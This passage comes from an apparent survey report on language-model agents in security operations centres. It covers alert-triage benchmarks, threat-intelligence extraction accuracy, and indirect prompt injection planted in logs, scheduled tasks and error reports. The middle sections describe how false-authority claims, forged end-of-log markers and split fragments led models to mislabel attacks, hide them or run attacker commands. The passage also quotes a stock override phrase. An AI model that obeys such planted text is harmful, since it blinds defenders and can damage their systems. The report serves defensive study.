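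Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can also mislead. In the same example, a system that dismissed all 10,000 alerts would be 99.9% accurate and miss every attack. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.2% accuracy in grading the risk of alerts with specially trained models. A SOC can't work out from that figure alone how many attacks the system would miss.

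### Other tests of alert investigation

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested 11 models on investigating incidents and sorting alerts. They gave the models the relevant network traffic file with each alert, so the models didn't have to find the evidence themselves. GPT-5 was 98% accurate on one set of 100 alerts and 97.1% on another of 35. The smaller set contained only five attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them, a miss rate of 20%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 96% and 88.6% accurate on the same two sets.

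Finding the evidence is the harder part, as *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) shows with eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. An agent has to answer 589 questions, such as which account an intruder used, by querying 57 tables of logs. It gets one point for a correct answer and part of a point if it finds only some of the clues on the way. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4.1, the model in the main ALERT-BENCH experiments, scored 0.338, so newer models might also miss fewer alerts in ALERT-BENCH. However, *ExCyTIn-Bench* doesn't test whether agents can decide when to dismiss an alert, and a model that is better at finding evidence could still give up too early.

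The agents in this test relied heavily on alerts that other software had raised. When the researchers removed the alert tables and left only the raw logs, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alert tables, GPT-4o scored 0.459, partly because the researchers had written the questions from those tables. Microsoft staff helped build the benchmark, which the company says it also uses to evaluate AI features in its own security products.

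An agent can also avoid wrongly dismissing an alert by answering "uncertain". *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested models that could give this answer as well as "malicious" or "benign". Each model received an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", with half an hour of logs from either an attack or a quiet period, and investigated both cases 100 times.

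When the models saw only the alert and a short statistical overview of the logs, none of them called the attack malicious. When they could choose which searches to run, GPT-5-mini called it malicious in all 100 runs, Qwen3 30B in 95, Claude 3 Haiku in 94 and Gemma 3 27B in 81. But GPT-5-mini also answered "uncertain" in every run on the quiet period, so an analyst would still have had to triage every harmless alert. Claude 3 Haiku correctly called the quiet period benign in 89 runs. A hundred runs on one attack measure how consistent a model is, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a different attack.

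*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that triage agents can reduce missed detections, based on a test with only six synthetic alerts. The agent tested, built on a Mistral model, made no mistakes and caught one more attack than a set of fixed rules.

### Agents in working SOCs

Evidence from working SOCs shows how analysts use language models, but not how many attacks the models miss. Singh and colleagues studied 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 31% of the queries were about understanding commands and 22% were about writing or editing text. The analysts used the model as an assistant and made the decisions themselves.

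*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of an agent in daily use. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months and built an agent around the team's routine. The agent looks up suspicious addresses, finds the computer and person involved, and drafts a report for the analyst. It runs on the SOC's own hardware and has read-only access, so a bad investigation can waste time but can't change the SOC's systems.

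Other experienced analysts had access to the agent for the last four months. They reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. The estimate compares measured times with the analysts' recollection of how long the work took by hand. Analysts also chose when to use the agent, so they may have picked the tickets that suited it. They trusted it more when its evidence was easy to check, so the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had looked up.

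Banstola and colleagues found only seven outright conflicts between the agent's verdict and the analyst's. This is encouraging, but the analysts had read the agent's report before deciding, which may have influenced them. An attack that both the agent and the analyst overlooked would also count as agreement.

Figures for analysts working without an agent are also uncertain. Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that experienced analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. But a SOC can count only the attacks that someone eventually discovers, so the true detection rate may be lower.

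## Instructions hidden in logs and alerts

In those triage tests, the attackers did not try to influence the model. Real attackers can try, because they choose some of the text that logs record. A web server records the address each visitor requested and their user agent, a line of text in which the browser identifies itself. A login server records the username that someone tried, even if no such user exists. An attacker can replace any of this text with an instruction to a language model.

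### Text the attacker writes and the defender stores

An attacker can get an instruction to a model much more easily through logs than through a web page, which the model may never visit. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the defender stores the attacker's traffic by design, and that a single request can carry both an intrusion attempt and an instruction to call it harmless. The SOC can't simply discard this text, because a strange web address or username may be the best evidence of the attack.

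An attacker doesn't need an account to put text in an internal log. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) notes that applications often write error messages containing the input that caused the error, so a visitor can add text to the log by submitting something the program can't process. Logging software may shorten or rewrite some fields before they reach the SIEM, but others arrive intact. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists the attacker-written fields that survive in a working SIEM.

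### From web request to false summary

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* shows how one log entry can produce a false summary. A researcher at the security company requested a website's home page and added an instruction to the end of the user agent. The instruction was for any model summarising the log to replace the visitor's network address with another and not mention the change.

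The server answered the request normally and wrote one line to its log, with the true address at the start and the altered user agent at the end. The researcher's software then gave that line to a chatbot instructed to summarise logs for security analysts. The chatbot's summary gave the correct time, page and browser but the false address. It also left out the planted instruction, so nothing in it looked unusual.

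The log entry was still accurate and showed both the true address and the instruction, but an analyst who read only the summary might have blocked a harmless address while the attacker carried on. The same method worked when the researcher put the instruction in the requested URL, and when a second model summarised a failed login with the instruction in the username.

LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* repeats the attack with Windows, which records the username and domain of every failed login. The documentation the researcher found limits usernames to 20 characters, but Windows recorded 120 characters in each field. That left enough room for instructions that made a model attribute the failed login to a payroll computer. The model's response then advised the analyst to investigate the false address, which could distract a SOC during a real attack elsewhere.

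LevelBlue reported the length of the fields to Microsoft, whose security response team decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. LevelBlue was testing what Windows records, and it does not name the model that wrote the summary. A shorter limit would give attackers less space in this log, but the web standard sets no maximum length for a user agent. LevelBlue published only one response for each attack, so its demonstrations show that the method can work but not how often.

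### Which instructions work

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such attacks succeed against gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tested four types of instruction against four levels of defence on three tasks: classifying a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. Each of the 48 combinations used 200 invented log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing and SQL injection. The researchers added an instruction to each of these 120 entries and left the others unchanged.

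The table gives the share of malicious entries for which each type of instruction succeeded when the model had no defences.

| Type of instruction | How it works | Classed as benign | Corrupted summary | Advice to take no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | Tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | Claims that a security manager has approved the entry | 68% | 49% | 34% |
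| Imitated structure | Imitates the end of the log and adds a forged verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Imitated encoding | Makes an override look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Direct overrides, such as "ignore previous instructions", never made a model class a malicious entry as benign, with or without defences. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that model makers have trained their models to resist this well-known attack. A SOC that tests its assistant only with direct overrides could therefore conclude that the assistant is safe when other attacks would still work.

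False authority was the most effective attack on classification, succeeding with 82 of the 120 entries. The entries still contained the evidence of the intrusion, but the model gave more weight to the supposed manager's approval. This weakness is hard to train away completely because a SOC assistant also has to use genuine analyst notes, such as a record that a scan was part of an approved test.

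### Why summaries are easiest to corrupt

A classifier has only a few possible answers, so an attack on it has to change the label. An attack on a summary can also change which evidence the model mentions or how serious it makes that evidence sound. In one example from Pandey and Bhujang, a forged end-of-log marker was enough to make the model describe an obvious SQL injection attempt as routine traffic.

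Most corrupted summaries were less explicit. When no defences were in place, imitated structure almost never produced a summary that labelled the entry benign, but 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Software that checks summaries for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of these corrupted summaries.

Some of the difference between tasks comes from the scoring, since the researchers counted several kinds of failure in a summary but only one in a classification. But none of the summaries failed when the same kinds of entry contained an instruction with imitated encoding, so the failures probably came from the imitated structure rather than a general weakness at summarising attacks.

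### Comparing defences in the prompt

Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences that a developer can add without changing the model or the SIEM. In the simplest, the developer puts tags around each field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The second adds a filter that replaces suspicious phrases before the model reads them. The third keeps the tags, drops the filter, and restricts the model's output to fixed options, such as three labels or a few prewritten sentences.

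The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed options. These averages include the two types of attack that almost always failed, which a real attacker would avoid. The next table shows only the most successful attack against each defence.

| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
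| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and fixed options | 33% | 38% | 20% |

By this measure, fixed options are no longer the best defence for every task. False authority succeeded against 33% of classifications with fixed options and 15% with tags alone. Differences of less than about nine percentage points could be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang think the model may have accepted the false claim before choosing its answer, and that fewer options pushed more of those answers towards "benign". They did not test this explanation, but the result means a SOC should test each defence on the task it will protect.

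Combining defences can reduce the success rate further. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on LogInject-1.0, a collection of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 are malicious. The attacks tried to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take control of the output. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and 88.2% at most. Using input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks together reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

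If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would still have about a 58% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Attempts on a real system are not independent, since the same text may fail every time, but an attacker can change the wording.

Karanjai and colleagues also split instructions across several log entries, so that each entry a filter checked on its own contained only a harmless fragment. The model read the entries together and could combine the fragments. This attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. To catch it, a filter would have to examine the whole prompt and detect instructions that look like ordinary log text.

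### A simulator that predicted the wrong attacks

Running thousands of tests on a commercial model costs money, and its answers can change when the supplier updates it. For these reasons, Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator, a program that imitates the model's decisions using findings from earlier studies. The simulator always gives the same answer to the same test, so it is useful for checking that the testing software works.

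The simulator did not predict the real model's behaviour well. It predicted that, without defences, direct overrides would succeed against 92% of classifications, but none succeeded against the real model. Its predictions were wrong by 22 to 30 percentage points on average, depending on the task. The correlation between predicted and actual results was between 0.22 and 0.47, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

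The main reason is that the earlier studies tested models that often obeyed direct overrides, whereas gpt-4o-mini did not. The simulator also underestimated how well imitated structure would work once the researchers added defences. A SOC that relies on published success rates for an older model could make the same mistake.

### Agents that run repair commands

An agent that can repair systems may act on a false log entry by itself, whereas a false summary does harm only if someone acts on it. Shah tested eight models as agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. The models could read logs and propose commands, which the test software intercepted before the commands ran. The attacks were 32 records, such as logs and error reports, each containing a harmful command that was often presented as the approved fix. Each model was tested on each record five times, for a total of 160 runs per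 model.

When the prompt said that the agent could investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of runs. The rate was 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.5% for GPT-4o, 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the commands would have downloaded and run an attacker's program, and six of the eight models issued at least one of these.

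The wording of the attack made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five runs but followed a command that cited an invented operating procedure in all five. An agent that repairs systems is supposed to follow operating procedures, so Shah's attacks resembled the instructions it normally needs.

Recognising an attack did not always stop an agent from doing damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected an injection in 115 of the 160 runs and never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised an instruction to send data to an outside address. It removed the address but still issued the rest of the command, which changed a production setting.

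Shah also gave the agents ten harmless records, some of which described completed repairs. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of these runs and Claude Opus in 18%. These agents could therefore damage a system by treating an old report as a current instruction, even if nobody had tampered with the log.

With a prompt to report their findings and not carry out repairs, most models never or almost never issued the planted command, but Llama still did in 30% of runs. The prompt also removed the main benefit of a repair agent. If a SOC only wants a report, it can get stronger protection by not giving the agent a tool that runs commands.

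Commercial injection filters did little to help. These separate classifiers, often called guardrails, scan text for attacks. Microsoft's filter detected one of Shah's 32 malicious records and Google's detected none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI detected one and also flagged a harmless record, while Amazon's did not inspect text returned by tools. The filters caught the same instructions when Shah presented them without the surrounding log text, so a buyer can learn little about how a filter will work in a SOC from a demonstration with isolated phrases. Google told Shah, in response to his report, that its reward programme does not cover ways around its safety guardrails.

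### Forensic agents

After a break-in, investigators collect records from the affected computers to find out what the intruder did. The intruder controls those computers and so can plant text in places that a website visitor can't reach. Nakajima demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, on an agent connected through MCP to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence and runs commands on many computers.

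Nakajima, who works in incident response at NTT Data, created a scheduled task, a Windows feature that intruders can use to restart their software. The task's settings contained an instruction and punctuation that imitated the end of Velociraptor's answer. MCP returns results in JSON, which uses brackets and quotation marks to separate pieces of data. The model could therefore treat the instruction as separate from the evidence, even though ordinary software would still read it as part of the task's settings.

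Nakajima used this method in three kinds of attack. The first made the agent report that it had found no threat, and the second made it describe a legitimate Windows task as suspicious. The third had the agent open a file to investigate further, which led it to run an attacker's program with Velociraptor's high-level permissions. From there the agent could also attack connected Linux computers and send data to an outside service. Giving the agent Velociraptor's more limited investigator role prevented the attacks that ran programs, but not the false reports.

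Nakajima then tested how often four models would hide the malicious task, using four versions of the analyst's request and running each combination 50 times. The most formal request set out the steps and required an answer in a fixed JSON format, with fields for the verdict, the reasons and the suspicious tasks. With this request, the attack succeeded in 12% of runs with gpt-oss-120B and in none with the other three models. With a request for a brief review, it succeeded in 34% to 100% of runs, and the rate for Qwen3-235B rose from 0% to 100%.

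These results are much better than the ones Pandey and Bhujang obtained with fixed options, possibly because the attack in Nakajima's demonstration told the agent to reply with a particular sentence, which did not fit the required format. The presentation includes no test of an attacker who knows the format and asks for a "not suspicious" verdict within it. The formal request also contained more detailed steps than the casual ones, so the format may not fully explain the results.

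### Why the figures can't be ranked

Results can depend heavily on the set-up, as Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* shows, so these figures don't establish that one type of assistant is safer than another. The project tested five small models that anyone can download. Each summarised web logs, one or more of which contained an instruction to refer the incident to the attacker's email address. Overall, the attack succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs.

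The attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs with one malicious entry among ten logs. It never succeeded with one among 50, although the model received the malicious entry every time. In some other tests the search software never retrieved the malicious entry, so a 0% success rate does not show whether the model would have resisted the attack. The attack worked best when the model received only a few entries, and an analyst investigating one suspicious visitor may well ask about only a few.

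The tests also counted different things as a success.

| Test | Models | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | gpt-4o-mini | A false label, a misleading summary or advice to take no action | 26.6% on average without defences |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Three commercial models | Hidden activity, a false alarm, leaked information or control of the output | 83.4% on average without defences |
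| Shah | Eight models | Issuing the planted command word for word | 0% to 86.2%, depending on the model |
| Nakajima | Four models | Hiding a malicious scheduled task | 0% to 100%, depending on the model and request |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Five small open models | Following the planted instruction in a summary | 16.1% overall |

The average also depends on which attacks are tested. Without the two attack types that almost always failed, Pandey and Bhujang's average would rise from 26.6% to about 51%. For the same reason, their 11.8% with fixed options and Karanjai and colleagues' 8.4% with layered defences don't show which defence is better. That would require testing both on the same model, logs and attacks.

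Results can vary widely for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command in Shah's test, but a few months later researchers at the security startup Tenet hijacked it in about nine out of ten attempts. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how they put a false security finding in the user-agent field of a request, which Cloudflare's firewall blocked and recorded. When someone asked a coding agent to review the blocked request, the agent responded to the false finding by changing the records that direct visitors to the company's website, so that visitors were sent to the attacker instead.

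Tenet's attack targeted a particular connection between an agent and Cloudflare, while Shah used the same 32 records for every model. The two tests also used different software and instructions for the model. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet separately had one AI agent revise an attack after each refusal until it worked on another agent. Tenet sells protection against hijacked agents, so it benefits from a high success rate, but its result shows that a score of zero on a fixed set of attacks doesn't mean a model is immune.

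### Attempts seen outside the laboratory

All the success rates above come from tests that researchers set up. Tenet came closer to a real attack in an earlier project, which targeted AI assistants in use at real companies through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Many websites publish the identifier needed to send a report to their Sentry account, so outsiders can submit false reports. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code after the researchers sent such reports. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem in June 2026.

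Some malicious programs contain text meant for AI reviewers. Nakajima cites a malware sample, found by the security company Check Point, with text instructing any model that read it to report no malware. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts the company found on its own network in March 2026, with thousands of lines addressed to AI reviewers. The people who wrote them were using Cloudflare's servers to run proxies, which pass on other people's internet traffic. Finding these attempts to deceive models that review code doesn't establish that they succeeded.

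Cloudflare then added similar comments to 100 scripts that it knew were malicious or abusive, and tested seven models on them. When the comments took up less than 1% of a file, the models detected 53.3% of the scripts on average, down from 67.3% without comments. When the comments took up more than a quarter of a file, detection rose to 99%, because the repeated claims of safety looked suspicious. The thousands of lines in the real scripts may therefore have made them easier to catch. Hiding malicious code in a large file worked better than adding any comment. Detection fell to between 12% and 18% for files over three megabytes.

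None of these cases involves a real intruder using a log entry to mislead a SOC's model. Attackers may not have tried it much, or their targets may not have noticed. A successful attack could produce an ordinary-looking summary and a closed alert, and the SOC would discover it only if someone compared the summary with the log.

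## Extracting and writing threat intelligence

Threat intelligence analysts work mostly with text from outside their organisation, such as security companies' reports, news articles and forum posts. They turn it into briefs for executives and into lists and rules that security software applies automatically. An error in a brief may mislead a reader, but if the error is in a list, the software can block a legitimate website before anyone has read the report behind it.

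Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built *CyberThreat-Eval* from the daily work of Microsoft's threat intelligence team. The test covers the job from choosing an article to writing the report. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had trained further on Microsoft's security data. All four models are old by late 2026, so newer tests of the same steps also matter.

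### Choosing reports and searching further

The models had to decide which of 488 articles contained enough usable information to investigate. The published rates imply that the analysts accepted 99 of them. Given a short description of each article, GPT-4o accepted 273, including 98 of the analysts' 99. That would have cut the number of articles to investigate by 44%. o3-mini accepted only 226 but missed nine of the 99. All four models accepted more irrelevant articles when they read the full text instead of the description.

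A wrongly accepted article wastes an analyst's time, and Microsoft's analysts said one incident usually takes several hours. If the models wrongly reject an article, nobody extracts its warnings. The models also gave accepted articles a priority from 1 to 5, but their priorities matched the analysts' in only 55% to 60% of cases.

The next task was to search the web for pages that added something to an article. GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 useful pages for each of 55 articles and o3-mini found 3.0, while the two further-trained models found fewer than 0.4. Another language model judged whether a page was useful. It was instructed to look for new facts or analysis but not to check whether they were true, so a page of invented details could have counted as useful. In real work, a false page at this stage can affect every later step.

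### Extracting indicators and vulnerabilities

An indicator of compromise is a trace that helps identify an attack, such as an internet address, a domain name or the hash that serves as a file's fingerprint. On a set of 1,310 indicators, precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.85 for o3-mini and 0.88 for the further-trained GPT-4o. One model mistook the identifier of a saved version of source code for the hash of a malicious file.

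Recipients often load shared indicators straight into blocklists. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harmless value wrongly shared as an indicator can therefore cause false detections at every organisation that receives it, whereas a missing indicator means one missed chance to detect an attack. If the harmless value is the address of a cloud service, staff may lose access to that service.

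Earlier studies of extraction reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89, but they tested passages of only 18 to 106 words. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words and found precision of 0.76. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to identify the attacking group, the start of its campaign, the vulnerabilities it exploited and how it got in. Precision for vulnerabilities was 0.67 to 0.72, so about three in ten of those the models listed were wrong. A company that patched the wrong ones first would take longer to fix the ones the attackers were using.

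Examples in the prompt and further training had mixed effects in tests by Mezzi and colleagues, although they conclude that neither helped much. Examples raised all three models' precision on vulnerabilities by six or seven points, while further training cut Mistral's precision on group names from 0.89 to 0.68.

They suspected that the models confused a report's main subject with its background, since a report on one attack often mentions other groups and older vulnerabilities. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) examined this with newer models on the same collection of reports. Qian estimated that 65.6% of the wrong answers were background mentions, 19.9% were relevant items missing from the answer key, and 1.2% had no support in the text. These shares are approximate because language models, rather than people, sorted the errors. But they suggest that checking whether a vulnerability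 appears in the report will miss the most common mistake.

In Qian's study, precision for vulnerabilities was only 0.06 to 0.07 on the main test set. The two studies scored answers differently, so this doesn't mean that newer models are worse. Qian counted every vulnerability a model listed against an answer key with at most two per report, while Mezzi and colleagues, by Qian's account, matched only each report's main vulnerabilities. The flagship model in Qian's study, GPT-6.1-Sol, did no better on vulnerabilities than two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

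An organisation investigating its own incident has no finished report to read. To imitate this situation, Vasan and colleagues ran malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records everything a program does. They gave 45 of these recordings to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2. The models found 25% to 31% of the 1,472 indicators, often overlooking files with ordinary names. Of the indicators Claude reported, 78% were correct, compared with 51% for GLM. A simple rule that listed everything the malware created or changed found every indicator, but only 41% of its list was correct.

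*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tests extraction from malicious scripts. The best models had an F1 score of about 65 out of 100, compared with 22.4 for the best pattern-matching program. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of correct items that a system finds). Models are better than simple rules at leaving out harmless values, but an analyst can't assume that the models' lists are complete.

### Mapping behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK

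MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Each technique has a code, such as T1059.001 for running commands through PowerShell, a Windows tool. Security teams compare the codes in a report with the techniques their systems can detect. If a code is wrong, they may look for something the attacker never did, or wrongly believe that they are already protected.

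Identifying attack techniques was the weakest step in *CyberThreat-Eval*. Against 1,565 technique labels, o3-mini had the highest precision, 0.35, and found 18% of the techniques. GPT-4o found 23% with a precision of 0.28. One answer paired a code with the name of a different technique. Ryan, Noor and Erfan (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, found similar problems in open-source models, the best of which had an F1 of 0.22 out of 1. Agreement between the human annotators was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the labels are disputable.

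The newer models that Vasan and colleagues tested did much better, with an F1 of 0.71 to 0.72, while a public library of detection rules scored 0.16 on the same evidence. These models read sandbox recordings rather than articles, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from better models. Claude Opus 4.8 found 227 of 254 techniques but also listed 161 that the evidence did not support. All three models missed masquerading, in which malware is disguised as a legitimate file or program. It occurred in 21 recordings, which would account for 21 of Claude's 27 misses. An analyst can check for it separately.

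### Naming the attacker

When a report named the group responsible, the models in Mezzi and colleagues' test extracted the right name in 87% to 89% of cases. They did worse when they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Given a group's name and a short description, they identified its country in 70% to 78% of cases. Gemini and Mistral almost never identified the type of group, such as criminal or state-backed.

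A company that wrongly believes criminals attacked it may prepare for a ransom demand while a foreign intelligence service copies its files. An agent should therefore take an attribution from a source it can cite rather than from memory. None of these tests required a model to work out who was behind an unattributed attack, which is much harder than copying a name.

### Writing reports and detection rules

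Chen and colleagues also had the models describe the attacker and the cause of the incident reported in each of 412 articles. A language model graded the text from 1 to 5, using criteria that they had refined until it agreed with experts in more than 95% of cases. For accuracy, o3-mini scored 3.7 on attackers and 4.6 on causes, while GPT-4o scored 1.5 and 3.5. Some drafts were correct but too short to be useful, giving a group's name and affiliation without its history or usual targets.

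Microsoft's analysts use a system that searches for more sources, checks technical details against databases such as VirusTotal, and learns from experts' corrections. The paper's text reports a 26-point gain in the precision of indicators, but its results table shows only two to five points. The system also pointed out that many MikroTik devices had shipped with an administrator account and a blank password, a detail that an analyst had overlooked after reading several articles.

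Organisations often share findings as STIX files, which link each piece of malware to its indicators and techniques. In Vasan and colleagues' test, every file the models wrote had a valid format, but GPT-5.5 included 67 links when only 38 were correct. Software that checks only the format would accept a file that links a hash to the wrong malware.

Analysts also turn reports into detection rules, which search logs for signs of an attack. A rule will miss the attack if it is too narrow and add false alerts to the triage queue if it is too broad. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 tasks based on 37 public reports. The agent had to find the relevant report, explore logs from a simulated attack, and write and test a rule. The final rule counted for 65% of the score and the earlier steps for the rest.

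Claude Opus 4.6 came first among 16 model configurations on *CTI-REALM*, scoring 0.637 out of 1. Across all models, the average was 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers but 0.282 for attacks on cloud systems, where the agent had to connect events from several logs. Microsoft later added Claude Mythos Preview in its *CTI-REALM* blog post, which gives a top score of 0.685, presumably for that model. This is the clearest like-for-like comparison with a newer model, and the gain is within the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6.

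When the researchers also removed the agents' access to the reports, the scores of five leading models fell by 0.077 to 0.150. They attribute the drop to worse detection rules, but most of it comes from points the agents could no longer earn for finding the right report. Rule quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each task already described the behaviour to detect, so the test is a weak measure of how well agents use what they read.

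### Consistency and calibration

Mezzi and colleagues repeated their tests ten times with the same settings and called the models inconsistent. The ranges they calculated for the average scores were at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 wide for questions answered from memory, so overall performance hardly changed between runs. Individual answers may have varied more, because a new error in one report can cancel out a correction in another.

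They also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are correct. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If it gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 50 are correct, the gap is 10 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

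(100 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.10) ÷ 200 = 0.20

GPT-4o, the only model whose calibration could be measured, had a calibration error of 0.16 for group names and 0.28 for vulnerabilities, where zero is perfect. A rule such as "accept anything above 90% confidence" would therefore let through more errors than the threshold implies.

Qian instead asked the newer models how confident they were. They usually gave 80% or more, even when few of their answers were correct, and the calibration error for vulnerabilities was 0.84 to 0.94. Running the same extraction five times and counting how often each vulnerability appeared reduced the error to between 0.16 and 0.21. In a simulation, analysts who reviewed only the top fifth of vulnerabilities by this count would have seen 96% of the correct ones. The method failed for group names, where 11 of the first 13 answers were wrong.

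### False and planted reports

If an agent adds an attacker's false report to an automated feed, the claim can reach blocklists and briefs at many organisations. The report can do this without hidden instructions like those attackers put in logs, so a prompt injection filter would not catch it.

Qian tested how much one false sentence could change the models' output. When the sentence stated that the attackers had used a fake vulnerability, DeepSeek-V4-Flash included the vulnerability in 95.6% of 45 cases and GLM-5.3-Flash included it in all of them. A sentence blaming an invented organisation succeeded with DeepSeek in 73.3% of cases and with GLM in 95.6%. DeepSeek sometimes included a fake vulnerability even when the sentence stated that it was unrelated to the attack. A false retraction made DeepSeek drop the real vulnerability in 34.1% of cases and GLM in 76.2%.

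The models were asked what was in the report, not whether it was true, and a person with only the altered report might also have believed most of these sentences. But the models' stated confidence was about as high for the fake items as for the real ones, and when Qian repeated the extraction, the fake items appeared about 89% of the time. Asking the same model again therefore gives little protection against a planted claim. Qian did not run this test on the flagship model.

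Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had evaluated agents for this work only without an attacker present. The review includes research on poisoning threat intelligence databases, but the studies that propose new agents don't test them against this attack. How often a planted report would succeed against a complete system, including its searches and human reviewers, is therefore unknown.

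### What a search reveals

An agent's searches can show outsiders what an organisation is investigating. Palmieri and colleagues note that with a cloud model, every query and the resulting intelligence pass through another company's systems. A search for a little-known piece of malware, together with the name of a subsidiary, could reveal a breach that the organisation has not announced. (Lawyers have stricter duties when they give suppliers access to confidential data.)

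An agent that opens a web address from a phishing email can alert the attacker, whose server records the visit. An attacker who sent a different address to each victim would know which victim had noticed the email, and could delete evidence or move to other machines before the security team responded.

Running a model on the organisation's own hardware keeps its prompts from reaching a model supplier. In Vasan and colleagues' tests, GLM 5.2, which organisations can run themselves, matched the two commercial models at mapping techniques and removing identifying details. They consider running the model locally close to a requirement for removing such details, because sending an unedited incident report to a supplier discloses what the organisation wants to hide. Analysts still have to check the result, because the models missed between 3 and 10 of 92 identifying details when the prompt prioritised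 keeping the report useful. When it prioritised privacy, GPT-5.5 missed only one but removed 50 harmless values.

Running a model locally doesn't hide its web searches. The team can have the model search stored copies of public reports and threat databases first, and require an analyst's approval before it opens an address connected to the attacker or sends a client's name to a search engine.

### Keeping the source and confidence of each claim

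A finished brief can make a confirmed fact and an anonymous rumour look equally reliable. To avoid this, the team can store each claim as a separate record and check it before it enters a brief, a feed or a detection rule:

1. Save a copy of the source and the exact passage that supports the claim. Software should confirm that the passage is in the copy, because the evidence that Qian's models cited closely matched the report in only 24% to 40% of cases.
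2. Read the surrounding text to see whether the passage describes this incident or only gives background.
3. Look up technical details in a separate reference, such as the ATT&CK catalogue for a technique's code or a list of the organisation's suppliers for an address.
4. Trace other reports back to their original evidence. Three articles that repeat one blog post count as one source.
5. Have an analyst set the confidence and write down the reason. The model's own confidence can help decide what to review first, after testing on that type of claim, but not what to believe.
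6. Attach the source, confidence and permitted use to the claim wherever it goes next.

The records for a hypothetical incident might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Other evidence | Confidence | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The malware contacted 203.0.113.7 | Security company's report | The organisation's firewall recorded the same contact from an infected computer | High | Block for 30 days, then review |
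| The attackers exploited vulnerability A | Same report, in a paragraph about an earlier attack | None | Rejected for this incident | None |
| Group X was responsible | Anonymous blog post | Two news articles, both citing the post | Low | Mention in the brief as unconfirmed |

If the security company later corrects its report, the team can search for every claim that relied on it, remove the block if necessary and tell anyone who received the brief.

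## Checking legal research and drafting

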